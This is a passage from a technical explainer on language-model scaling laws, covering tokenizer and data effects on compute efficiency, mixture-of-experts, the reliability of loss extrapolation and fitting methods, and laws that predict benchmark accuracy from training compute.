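where T is the average number of bytes per token and B₀, α and β are fitted constants. If β were 1, the best number of tokens per parameter would be the same for every tokenizer. If β is 0.5, the lab should divide any savings equally between parameters and text, which keeps the number of bytes per parameter constant. The fitted β was 0.48 for the models with internal tokens and 0.45 for those with ordinary tokenizers, and α was also close to 0.5. For English text the best ratio was about 60 bytes per parameter.

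The table converts 60 bytes into tokens and gives the lowest loss, in bits per byte, that each ordinary tokenizer reached at two budgets.

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Tokens per parameter | Loss at 10^19 FLOPs | Loss at 2 × 10^21 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 | 1.268 | 0.903 |
| Llama 3's, with 90 percent of its vocabulary disabled | 3.71 | 16 | 1.082 | 0.847 |
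| Llama 3's | 4.57 | 13 | 1.064 | 0.848 |
| SuperBPE, which allows tokens of several words | 6.16 | 10 | 1.068 | 0.858 |

These losses also give the compute-equivalent gain of a tokenizer. A model using Llama 3's tokenizer needed about an eighth of the compute to match the loss the character model reached with 10^20 FLOPs, and about a sixth to match its loss at 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The advantage shrinks with scale, unlike the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Shorter tokens did better as budgets grew, and in the largest runs the tokenizer with most of its vocabulary disabled was slightly ahead of the full one. Differences that small don't prove much, but the fitted optimal token length also falls, from 3.7 bytes at 10^20 FLOPs to 3.3 at 2 × 10^21.

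The ratio of 60 bytes per parameter applies to English. At 10^20 FLOPs, the best ratio was 58 for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian, which needs about twice as many bytes as English to express the same content. To isolate this effect, the team padded English text with dummy bytes until it was twice as long, and the best ratio rose from 62 to 91 bytes per parameter. It would have stayed at 62 if only bytes mattered and doubled if only the amount of information mattered, so neither bytes per parameter nor information per parameter is exactly constant across languages.

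### Better text for the same compute

Comparing corpora is harder than comparing architectures, because the loss depends on how predictable the text is. A model trained on repetitive text can have a low loss on text of the same kind and still be worse at everything else, so researchers usually measure the gain from better data with task scores.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) takes one public model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trains models on the combinations, with budgets of up to 10^19 FLOPs. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to choose web pages. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer model recipes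 gave a gain of 3.7.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But multiplying the two compute gains gives a factor of 44, while the measured gain from changing both is a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year over six years. The small Transformer experiments showed a similar shortfall.

Patel and Han doubt that the large gain from data would hold for the biggest models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one may have plenty. Strict filtering also shrinks the corpus, so a lab may run out of text and have to repeat it. The choice of benchmarks also affects which dataset does best. The Pile, a mixed corpus with scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the test questions are in ordinary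 English prose.

Beren Millidge, among others, had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data was the main source of gains. The very largest figures need some caution, partly because a lab can move some of the compute into producing the training text. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a smaller model that learned from BERT's outputs and kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

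In larger controlled tests for *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, DatologyAI trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each, using about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOPs per model, and changed only the text. Half the text was English and half was in one of 13 other languages. Improving only the English half raised scores in the other languages by an average of 3.9 percent relative to their baseline. Improving both halves, with a separate selection process for each non-English language, raised them by 16.9 percent. Translating randomly chosen English pages into the other languages hardly helped, but translating high-quality pages raised scores by 5.1 percent.

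The company also reports that its models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, match strong public models while using 4 to 10 times fewer training FLOPs. Other developers trained the public models, so the differences reflect more than the effect of the training text. In one comparison, DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model, trained with 1.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, beat another company's 1.2-billion-parameter model, trained on 28 trillion tokens with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

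The second model was trained on over 23,000 tokens per parameter, far more than is efficient. Its excess loss would be 0.36 by the refit of the Chinchilla data, compared with 0.33 for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of the same text. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond DeepMind's runs, but they suggest that the larger model would have done better even without improved data. The tests on 60 billion tokens are better evidence for the value of data selection, though DatologyAI reports their results as scores rather than compute savings.

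### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek-V3's compute-equivalent gain should be measured against an ordinary model that reaches the same loss. Its 18-fold saving in operations per token is not the same as this gain, because a model of the same total size that used every parameter on every token would probably have reached a lower loss.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published comparisons that mixture-of-experts models give at most a twofold gain. They did not train any of these models, because the routing is difficult to get right at small scale. One study found a gain slightly below twofold, and another comparison at equal FLOPs suggests substantially less. A third found larger gains but did not hold compute equal. Newer methods for choosing the number of experts may do better at large scale.

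The saving in operations doesn't reduce the amount of text a lab needs. According to *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, the data needs of these models grow with total parameters rather than active ones. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later and larger model, at 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 32 trillion tokens by the total count and about 1 trillion by the active count. The slides also say that, in practitioners' experience, training for more than about two epochs hurts mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones. A lab with little text may therefore not get the full gain.

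### Magic's fifty-fold saving

The largest recent gain comes from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), Magic reports that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOPs. The run used about half the compute of GPT-3, and Magic estimates that it cost roughly $0.5 million.

Magic trained models with its own recipe at four scales, from about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOPs, and fitted a curve to their loss in bits per byte on held-out text. For each rival model, it found the point on its curve with the same loss and divided the rival's training compute by the compute at that point. Both counts use 6ND. These are the company's own measurements:

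| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private computer code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Recent research papers | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |

The gains range from 15 to 127. When Magic divided the research papers by subject, the gains were 12 to 22 on mathematics papers and 62 to 120 on computer science papers.

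Part of the spread arises because loss falls slowly as compute grows at this scale. On private code, Magic's loss was 0.202 bits per byte at about 10^23 FLOPs and 0.194 at ten times that, so a difference of 0.001 in measured loss corresponds to about a third more compute. Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training text and checked the rivals' losses in more than one software system, which matters when such small errors have large effects.

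The rest comes from what each developer chose to train on. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro score almost the same on private code, at 0.203 and 0.202 bits per byte, but Nemotron is well ahead on the maths solutions, at 0.619 against 0.678. Magic selected its text for programming and AI research and gives low priority to subjects such as local news and sport. If a rival used part of its budget on those subjects, the table doesn't measure what it gained.

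As a result, the compute Magic would need to match DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on the text used for the comparison. Matching it on maths solutions alone would take 1/127 of the compute, while matching it on maths papers as well would take 1/21, about six times as much. The headline figure of 50 times less compute is close to the results for private code and for research papers as a whole.

Magic attributes its gain to tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, and says many tricks that help tiny models don't help large ones. It doesn't give a separate figure for each change, so another lab couldn't tell which to copy. All the gains are in loss after pretraining, and they don't carry over to the finished DeepSeek and Kimi models, which go through further training before release.

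## Forecasting a large run's loss from small runs

A scaling law can closely match every run used to fit it and still predict the wrong loss for a larger run, so researchers test it on larger runs left out of the fit. Bryant applies two versions of this test to five published sets of language-model runs, one holding out the runs with the most compute and the other holding out the runs with the most tokens.

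Loss changes so slowly with compute that percentage errors in these tests should be compared with a baseline. According to the refit of the Chinchilla data, predicting no improvement from a hundredfold increase in compute, starting at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, would give an error of only 19 percent, so a forecast that is off by 5 percent is not a good one.

Some forecasts are much more accurate. The particle-physics study *Predict before you train* fitted its law to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOPs and then trained five models with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26 percent and the largest was 0.66 percent. For language models, *InfoLaw* (2026) uses a law that accounts for the quality of the training text. It predicted the loss for new mixtures of text and for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger than any in the fit, with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum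 of 0.96 percent. The average includes runs that were new only in their mixture, which are probably easier to predict than runs of larger models.

### How far the additive law extrapolates

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested the additive law on the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu's group had recovered. The law described all the runs well, including the largest, when they fitted it to the full set. Its predictions were clearly worse when they fitted it only to runs that used less compute, with the largest held-out run using 50 times the compute of the largest fitted one.

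They then trained their own models, with up to 2 billion parameters and up to 6 × 10^19 FLOPs, and compared the additive law with a new one, the noisy quadratic system. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the loss, in percent. The gap is the ratio of the largest held-out budget to the largest fitted budget.

| Models | Gap | Additive law, fitted runs | Additive law, held-out runs | New law, fitted runs | New law, held-out runs |
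|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-style | 1,024 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Pythia-style | 64 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Llama-style | 6 | under 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The additive law fits the small runs more closely than the new law does but predicts the large runs less well. In the Pythia-style runs, the two laws did about equally well up to a gap of about 20, and the additive law got worse quickly from about 100. The new law's error hardly depends on the gap, which suggests that its extra constants aren't just fitting noise in the small runs. Its errors are still many times larger than those in the physics study. The models were also unusual, with contexts of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of only 3,000, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary language models.

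The new law can also predict the effect of batch size. The additive law depends only on parameters and tokens, so it predicts the same loss whether a lab uses many small batches or a few large ones. On held-out runs that varied the batch size and used 4 to 16 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, the additive law's typical error was 17 percent, compared with 6 percent for the new law.

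A lab can therefore use the new law to choose a model size, batch size and number of steps together when time or memory is limited as well as compute. Li and Maddison tried this with limits on each, and the runs the law recommended came close to the best ones they found by training. The test budget was only 1.6 times the largest budget used to fit the law.

### The parts of the noisy quadratic system

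The noisy quadratic system replaces the language model with a much simpler learning problem, whose loss can be calculated exactly. The loss is a bowl with infinitely many independent directions, numbered in order of steepness, and training moves downhill along them. A model with N parameters can move only along the first N. With batch size B and S training steps, the loss is

loss = E + approximation error + bias + variance

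approximation error = sum over n > N of P/n^p

bias = sum over n ≤ N of (P/n^p) × (1 − Q/n^q)^(2S)

variance = sum over n ≤ N and k ≤ S of (QR/(B × n^(q+r))) × (1 − Q/n^q)^(2(S−k))

P, p, Q, q, R, r and E are fitted constants, and an eighth constant improves the predictions for small batches.

The approximation error comes from directions the model is too small to have, and the bias comes from those it has but hasn't finished learning. Direction n initially contributes P/n^p to the loss, and each step reduces what remains by a fixed proportion. This proportion is smaller for later directions. With the constants Li and Maddison fitted to runs with the Adam optimizer, the contribution of the 1,000th direction halves about every 22 steps, and that of the millionth about every 1,300.

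The variance comes from estimating each update from a limited batch of text. Every step adds some random movement, which later steps gradually undo. Doubling the batch halves the variance, but with a fixed number of tokens it also halves the number of steps, which increases the bias.

### Why the loss follows power laws

Neither exponent in the additive law has to be put in by hand, because both come out of these sums. The total of P/n^p over all directions beyond N is close to

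P / ((p − 1) × N^(p−1))

so the approximation error is a power law in N. The bias works in a similar way. After S steps, training has mostly learned the directions up to a number proportional to S^(1/q), and the rest contribute a loss that falls as S^(−(p−1)/q). At a fixed batch size, steps are proportional to tokens, which gives the token term of the additive law.

The values for the Adam runs, p = 1.12 and q = 0.59, give exponents of 0.12 for parameters and 0.20 for tokens, well below the 0.35 and 0.37 of the Chinchilla refit. Much of the difference probably comes from the loss floor, which is only 0.45 here, since a lower floor goes with smaller exponents.

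Li and Maddison took this approach from theories of linear regression, in which a simple model predicts an output from a very large number of inputs. If the strength of the inputs and their usefulness for prediction both fall off as power laws (a power-law spectrum), the error falls as a power law in the number of inputs the model can use and in the number of examples. The variance takes different forms under different conditions, so it is harder to reduce to one formula. The additive law omits the variance, which may be why batch size has been difficult to include.

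A different theory starts from the rarity of what there is to learn. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, suppose that text contains features ranked from common to rare. The feature of rank r appears with a probability proportional to r^(−f), and not knowing it adds a loss proportional to r^(−w). After D independent draws, a model has probably seen the features up to a rank proportional to D^(1/f). The loss from the unseen ones then falls as

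D^(−(w−1)/f)

If f is 1.2 and w is 1.44, the exponent is 0.37, about the same as the refit's token exponent. A thousand times as much text then extends the known features to 316 times the previous rank and cuts the loss from unseen features by a factor of 12.6. These values of f and w were chosen to match the refit, so the agreement is not evidence for the theory. Making a prediction from the theory would require separate measurements of f and w. The theory also assumes that a model learns a feature from a single appearance.

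Even within the theory, the power law eventually fails if the number of features is finite, because the loss from unseen features then falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. In that case, the straight line on logarithmic axes is only the middle part of the curve, and small runs can't show where that part ends.

### Bias in the parabola method

Before a lab can forecast the loss of its best large run, it has to choose the model's size. Many labs use the fixed-budget method from the Chinchilla study. At each of several smaller compute budgets, they train models of different sizes and fit a parabola to the losses, with model size on a logarithmic axis. They take the parabola's lowest point as the best size for that budget, then extend a line through these best sizes to the large budget.

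Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that this method gives wrong answers even on artificial data without noise. The loss curve at a fixed budget isn't a parabola, and unless the exponents for parameters and tokens are equal, it rises faster on one side of its minimum than on the other. This shifts the fitted parabola's lowest point away from the true one. The shift is the same factor at every budget, so the method correctly estimates how fast the best size grows with budget but gets every recommended size wrong.

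The shift grows with the range of sizes in the sweep. With the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper and an extrapolation to 10^24 FLOPs, the error in the best token count was 0.3 percent when the sweep covered half to twice the best size, and 5.1 percent when it covered a sixteenth to 16 times that size. When one exponent was three times the other, the errors were 1.7 and 23 percent.

Real sweeps are also off-centre, because nobody knows the best size before running them. If the sweep's centre drifts further from the true minimum as the budget grows, the estimated growth rate is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation, reaching about 35 percent in the worst simulated combination.

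Czech and colleagues applied both the parabola method and a direct fit of the additive law to published runs for Meta's Llama 3, and extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs that its largest model used. The parabola method's estimate of the optimal token count was about 60 percent higher than the direct fit's. According to the direct fit, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, which they price at about $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

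The direct fit is also an extrapolation, and nobody trained the alternative model, so the 6.5 percent measures disagreement between the two methods more than a known loss. Most of the disagreement came from the design of the sweep. Removing budgets whose runs were off-centre or traced almost no valley brought the two methods close to agreement.

### Too little tuning

The additive law describes the best loss a model of a given size can reach with a given number of tokens, but the loss each model reaches in a sweep also depends on its learning rate, batch size and other settings.

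Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning is needed to fit a scaling law. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings, kept the best run for each size and number of tokens, and predicted the losses of models with up to 268 million parameters. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible, and with 16, the losses were too noisy for a reliable fit. The law appeared with 64 configurations but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

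Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. With four random configurations at each size, the chance that at least one comes that close is about 28 percent for the smaller model and 73 percent for the larger. Small models will therefore tend to look worse than they are, as they did in Kaplan's sweep.

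Other choices mattered less. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error on the largest models by 98 percent, but the losses roughly followed a law without this step. All six tested ways of counting parameters gave a reasonable law. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the counting method explains part of the gap between Kaplan's and DeepMind's advice, because a law can predict loss fairly well and still give the wrong split between parameters and tokens.

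Small runs take little enough compute to allow extensive tuning. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, a single run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. But even many small runs don't make distant forecasts reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out because the estimated loss floors varied widely.

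The assumed loss floor affected a comparison of two Transformer designs, one that rescales the numbers before each block of a layer and one that rescales them after. Rescaling before the block did better at the sizes trained. If each design had its own floor, the fitted curves crossed at larger sizes, where rescaling after the block was forecast to do better. If the two shared a floor, rescaling before the block stayed ahead.

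### Too many constants for the data

Within a sweep, a little noise can make a higher floor with a larger exponent hard to distinguish from a lower floor with a smaller one. Suppose a lab trains three models with plenty of text, each twice the size of the one before, and the true losses are 2.400, 2.320 and 2.256. The drops are 0.080 and 0.064, so the second is 0.8 times the first. This gives an exponent of 0.32 and a floor of 2.00.

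Now suppose random variation makes the middle loss 2.322. The drops become 0.078 and 0.066, which gives an exponent of 0.24 and a floor of 1.89. An error of 0.002 in one loss moves the floor by 0.11.

Adding constants to the law makes the fit more ambiguous, although more runs average out some of the noise. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, derive a law with three power-law terms for model size, because real curves bend away from a single power law. They warn against fitting the three-term law directly to a narrow set of small runs, where terms with similar exponents are nearly indistinguishable and extrapolating the fit magnifies the noise. Their method first subtracts neighbouring losses, as in the example above, so that the floor cancels and the remaining constants are easier to estimate. On held-out models from the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12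 billion parameters, the average error was 5.89 percent, and it was 10.22 percent for the versions trained on text without duplicates, both of which are large for a loss.

The five-constant additive law has a milder form of the same problem. Czech and colleagues found that even perfect data barely determine A and B, because changing either one near the best fit hardly affects the error. They recommend searching only over the exponents α and β. With those fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives their best values exactly. This makes the fitting program much more reliable, but it adds no information beyond what the runs contain.

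The number of constants alone doesn't determine how well a formula extrapolates. The noisy quadratic system has eight constants and extrapolated better than the additive law, which has five. Li and Maddison also fitted it to runs with different batch sizes, which help to estimate its noise constants.

### A comparison of fitting methods

Studies use different models and settings, so it is hard to tell which fitting method is best. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares several on the same runs. It draws on 4,524 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from language models of 16 million to 1 billion parameters. It also provides a program trained to predict the loss for any configuration, which other researchers can query within seconds instead of training a model.

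In the test, each method could use runs of up to 10^19 FLOPs and had to forecast the loss at 20 times that compute. The methods differed in how they chose the runs and which law they fitted to them. Across all the combinations, the additive law predicted the loss better than a power law without a floor, though the simpler power law was more reliable when an automatic search chose the runs.

The additive law predicted the best model size less reliably than it predicted loss, because the best size depends on ratios between constants that the data don't determine precisely. Extrapolating a line through the best sizes at smaller compute budgets worked better, provided that the runs had been planned to find those sizes.

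The stand-in weakens the comparison because its typical error on runs it hadn't seen was 0.27, apparently in units of loss, which is larger than many of the differences that matter in forecasting. The additive law also still held up at about the same gap of 20 times in Li and Maddison's experiment, so the benchmark doesn't test the range where the law failed.

### From a target loss back to compute

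To find the FLOPs needed for a target loss, a lab solves the additive law for C. At the best split between parameters and tokens, this gives

C ∝ (excess loss)^(−(α+β)/(αβ))

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* gives 0.283 for α and 0.435 for β, which makes the power about −5.8. Halving the excess loss then takes about 57 times the compute. The 95 percent intervals are 0.22 to 0.37 for α and 0.40 to 0.47 for β. The multiple is about 130 with both exponents at their lower ends and about 28 with both at their upper ends.

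The floor is a bigger source of error. Its fitted value is 1.35, so a target loss of 1.55 means an excess of 0.20. With the other fitted constants, the best run for that target has about 256 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, and takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOPs. The table shows how changing only the floor affects the estimate.

| Floor | Excess loss at the target | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
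| 1.00 | 0.55 | 7 × 10^21 |
| 1.30 | 0.25 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 1.35 | 0.20 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 1.40 | 0.15 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 1.60 | none | unreachable |

If the floor is 0.05 lower than the fitted value, the lab needs 1/3.7 of the estimated compute, and if it is 0.05 higher, the lab needs 5.4 times as much. The 95 percent interval for the floor is 1.0 to 1.6, the first and last rows of the table. With a floor of 1.0, the run needs 1/365 of the estimated compute, and with a floor of 1.6, no amount of compute reaches the target loss.

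Part of this range is artificial, because a fit with a different floor would also have different values for the other constants. Those differences would largely offset the change in the floor near the fitted runs, which had at most 600 million parameters, but would offset less of it at 256 billion. The fitted floor also depends on the optimizer, not just the text. On the same corpus and tokenizer, Li and Maddison's law gave a floor of 1.12 for models trained with plain gradient descent and 0.45 for models trained with Adam.

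The same error does far less harm when a lab forecasts loss from compute. If the lab plans to use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOPs and its estimate of the floor is wrong by 0.05, its forecast of the loss is also wrong by 0.05, or about 3 percent. At that point, 10 percent more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.2 percent, so a small error in loss becomes a much larger one when the lab estimates the compute needed to reach a target loss.

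The three-model example shows that the problem remains when all the constants are refitted. For a model 1,024 times the size of the first, the fit to the true losses predicts a loss of 2.043, and the fit with the noisy measurement predicts 1.988, a difference of under 3 percent. But the predicted size needed to reach a loss of 2.05 is 640 times that of the first model with the true losses and 130 times with the noisy measurement.

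The same method converts the errors of published forecasts into extra compute. If a law's predictions near the target loss of 1.55 are too low by 0.26 percent, the average error in the physics study, the lab needs about 13 percent more compute than the law predicts. If they are too low by 1 percent, it needs about 60 percent more, and if they are too low by 5 percent, about 17 times the predicted amount.

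## Predicting task performance from compute

A lab can predict a model's score on a maths or programming benchmark from training compute in two ways. It can forecast the loss and convert it into a score, or it can fit a curve directly to benchmark scores. Meta used the first method for Llama 3, replacing the ordinary loss with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. OpenAI used the second for GPT-4. It fitted a power law to smaller models' pass rates on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated from runs that used about a thousandth of the compute.

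### A direct law for accuracy

The nearest thing yet to the formula that Sharir and colleagues were missing comes from Apple. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, which cover school science, common sense, trivia, maths word problems and programming. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, the scores followed

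−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy as a fraction, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Rearranged, the law is Q = e^(−A/C^α), which is close to zero when compute is small and approaches 1 when it is very large. The law uses the logarithm of Q to produce this S-shape, because an ordinary power law for accuracy bends only one way. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, curve upward at low compute and flatten at high compute.

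With compute on a logarithmic axis, the curve is steepest where Q is about 37 percent. If α is 0.2, ten times the compute raises Q by at most 17 percentage points, and by less when Q is near 0 or 100 percent.

For multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone earns points, the Apple team rescaled the accuracy:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

A score of 62.5 percent on four-option questions then becomes 50 percent. The estimate of Q_random is the average score of ten small models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOPs, so it accounts for any advantage a model gets from the format of the questions.

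Krajewski and colleagues assume that a model with unlimited compute would answer everything correctly, so the law has no counterpart to the loss floor, the uncertain constant that caused the most error when a lab converted a target loss into compute. The assumption fails wherever the answer key contains mistakes.

### From a target score to a run

Solving the law for compute gives

C = (A / −ln Q)^(1/α)

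Two runs are enough to fix the constants. Suppose a lab tests two models on a benchmark without multiple-choice options. The first, trained with 10^21 FLOPs, scores 40 percent, and the second, with 10^22 FLOPs, scores 56 percent. The values of −ln Q are 0.916 and 0.580, a ratio of 1.58 for ten times the compute, so

α = log₁₀ 1.58 ≈ 0.20

Each halving of −ln Q therefore takes about 32 times the compute. With the law's assumed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, C also equals 120N², so the target score determines the model size and the amount of training text as well as the compute.

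| Accuracy | Compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (measured) | 10^21 | 2.9 billion | 58 billion |
| 56% (measured) | 10^22 | 9.1 billion | 180 billion |
| 70% | 1.2 × 10^23 | 31 billion | 620 billion |
| 80% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 100 billion | 2 trillion |
| 90% | 5.3 × 10^25 | 670 billion | 13 trillion |

The estimates in the lower rows are sensitive to small changes in the scores and assumptions. If the second model had scored 57 percent instead of 56, the estimate for 90 percent would halve to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOPs. If errors in the answer key limit every model to 95 percent, and the lab divides all its scores by 0.95 before fitting, the estimate rises to 4.2 × 10^26, eight times the figure in the table. The Apple team's law has a version with such a ceiling. The ceiling causes the same problem for accuracy near the top of the scale that the floor causes for loss.

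Fitting the law to more than two runs would give more stable estimates of the constants, and Krajewski and colleagues used dozens. They also left out any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because scores that low are mostly noise. In their experience, extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task, so a lab can't rely on a fit to very small models.

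### Errors on larger models

For the main test, the team fitted the law to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7 percent of the measured score. This relative error ranged from 0.55 percent on SciQ (science questions) to 13.4 percent on LBPP (programming), and was 9.7 percent on GSM8K (school maths problems).

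How much compute such an error represents depends on where the score lies on the curve. The paper gives errors both in points and as a percentage of the score, so the large models' scores can be roughly estimated. On GSM8K, an error of 5.6 points, or 9.7 percent of the score, implies a score of about 58 percent. If the law predicted 58 percent and the model scored 5.6 points less, the lab would need more compute than planned to reach the predicted score. The last two columns show the compute needed as a multiple of the planned compute, for α values of 0.2 and 0.4. Both values are illustrative, and for the multiple-choice tests the calculation assumes a guessing score of 25 percent.

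| Benchmark | Approximate score | Error in points | Error in percent | Compute needed, α = 0.2 | Compute needed, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 93% | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| HellaSwag | 80% | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| GSM8K | 58% | 5.6 | 9.7 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| HumanEval | 33% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| LBPP | 11% | 1.5 | 13.4 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

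The predictions with the smallest and largest percentage errors in accuracy are about equally accurate when those errors are converted to compute. A model at 93 percent accuracy has little left to gain, so improving by half a point takes a large increase in compute. Percentage errors in accuracy are therefore a poor guide to how well a lab could budget a training run.

An error of 1.1 to 2.3 times is much smaller than the errors from inverting a loss law over long extrapolations, but the extrapolation here was short. The additive loss law also worked over gaps of up to about 20 times in compute before it got worse. For longer extrapolations, the exponent α matters more than the error at the edge of the data. Going from 58 to 80 percent on GSM8K would take about 9 times the compute if α is 0.4 and about 90 times if it is 0.2.

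Krajewski and colleagues compared their two-constant law with the broken neural scaling law, a more flexible curve with six constants and a bend in the middle. The flexible curve had an average error of 5.0 percent. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the extra constants did not improve accuracy on average, though they helped a great deal on some benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the error was 0.6 percent for the flexible curve and 3.5 percent for the two-constant law.

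### Other ratios of text to parameters, and repeated attempts

The two-constant law applies at 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers train small models on far more text than that. For other ratios, the team borrowed the form of the additive loss law and dropped the floor:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This version was tested on runs left out of the fit: every run above 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and every run at 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The average error on these runs was 1.8 points, or 6.4 percent, compared with 4.1 percent on the runs used for the fit. A lab can use this version to estimate how much more training compute a smaller model, which takes less compute to run, would need to reach a given score.

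A user can also improve a score after training by letting the model try several times. Programming tests often report the pass rate at k attempts, which counts a problem as solved if any of the k programs works. On HumanEval the gain from extra attempts was larger for models trained with more compute, and the team added a term for this:

−ln Q = A × C^a × k^(b + d × ln C)

The three exponents, a, b and d, are fitted constants. For runs and numbers of attempts beyond the fitted range, the average error was 2.8 points, or 7.9 percent. A smaller model with more attempts may match a larger one with fewer, so the compute needed for a given pass rate depends on the number of attempts.

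### Going through the loss

The two-step route is attractive because researchers understand the first step, from compute to loss, much better than they understand benchmark scores. However, errors in the first step carry over into the second, for which *Blu-WERP* uses a logistic formula. Suppose the guessing score is 25 percent and k, the steepness of the curve, is 5. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss, which is only 2 percent of a loss of 2.5, changes the predicted accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. The second step also adds its own errors.

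Krajewski and colleagues tried both routes on the same models, with the same cut-off at 6 × 10^21 FLOPs:

| Route | Average error on larger models |
|---|---|
| Direct, two-constant law | 2.0% |
| Direct, broken scaling law | 2.7% |
| Through the loss, logistic conversion | 6.4% |
| Through the loss, linear conversion | 6.7% |

The paper describes these figures as averages over all the benchmarks, but they match the averages for just five, all multiple-choice: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The comparison is therefore good evidence for multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for maths, code or free answers. It also relies on one team's implementation of the rival method.

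The second step fit the data well on its own. When the team fitted accuracy to several candidate measures, including the loss on held-out text and the log-probability of the right answer, almost every one explained more than 95 percent of the variation in scores. The team believes that small errors in the first step grow in the second. A lab that has finished pretraining already knows the model's loss, so it avoids this problem and can predict scores from the loss with more confidence.

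### Tasks that follow no curve

Twelve benchmarks are a small sample, and larger models are known to improve on them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others, plotting each task's score against the loss. They counted a task as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after they transformed the loss, for example by taking its exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, met this standard. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, stayed flat and then jumped, or showed no trend or mostly noise.

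Part of the disagreement with Apple's results comes from how failure is defined. Lourie and colleagues count a score that stays flat and then jumps as a failure, since no one could extrapolate the right line from the flat part. An S-shaped law can describe such a score once the small models are past the flat part, but it can't describe scores that fell or varied erratically.

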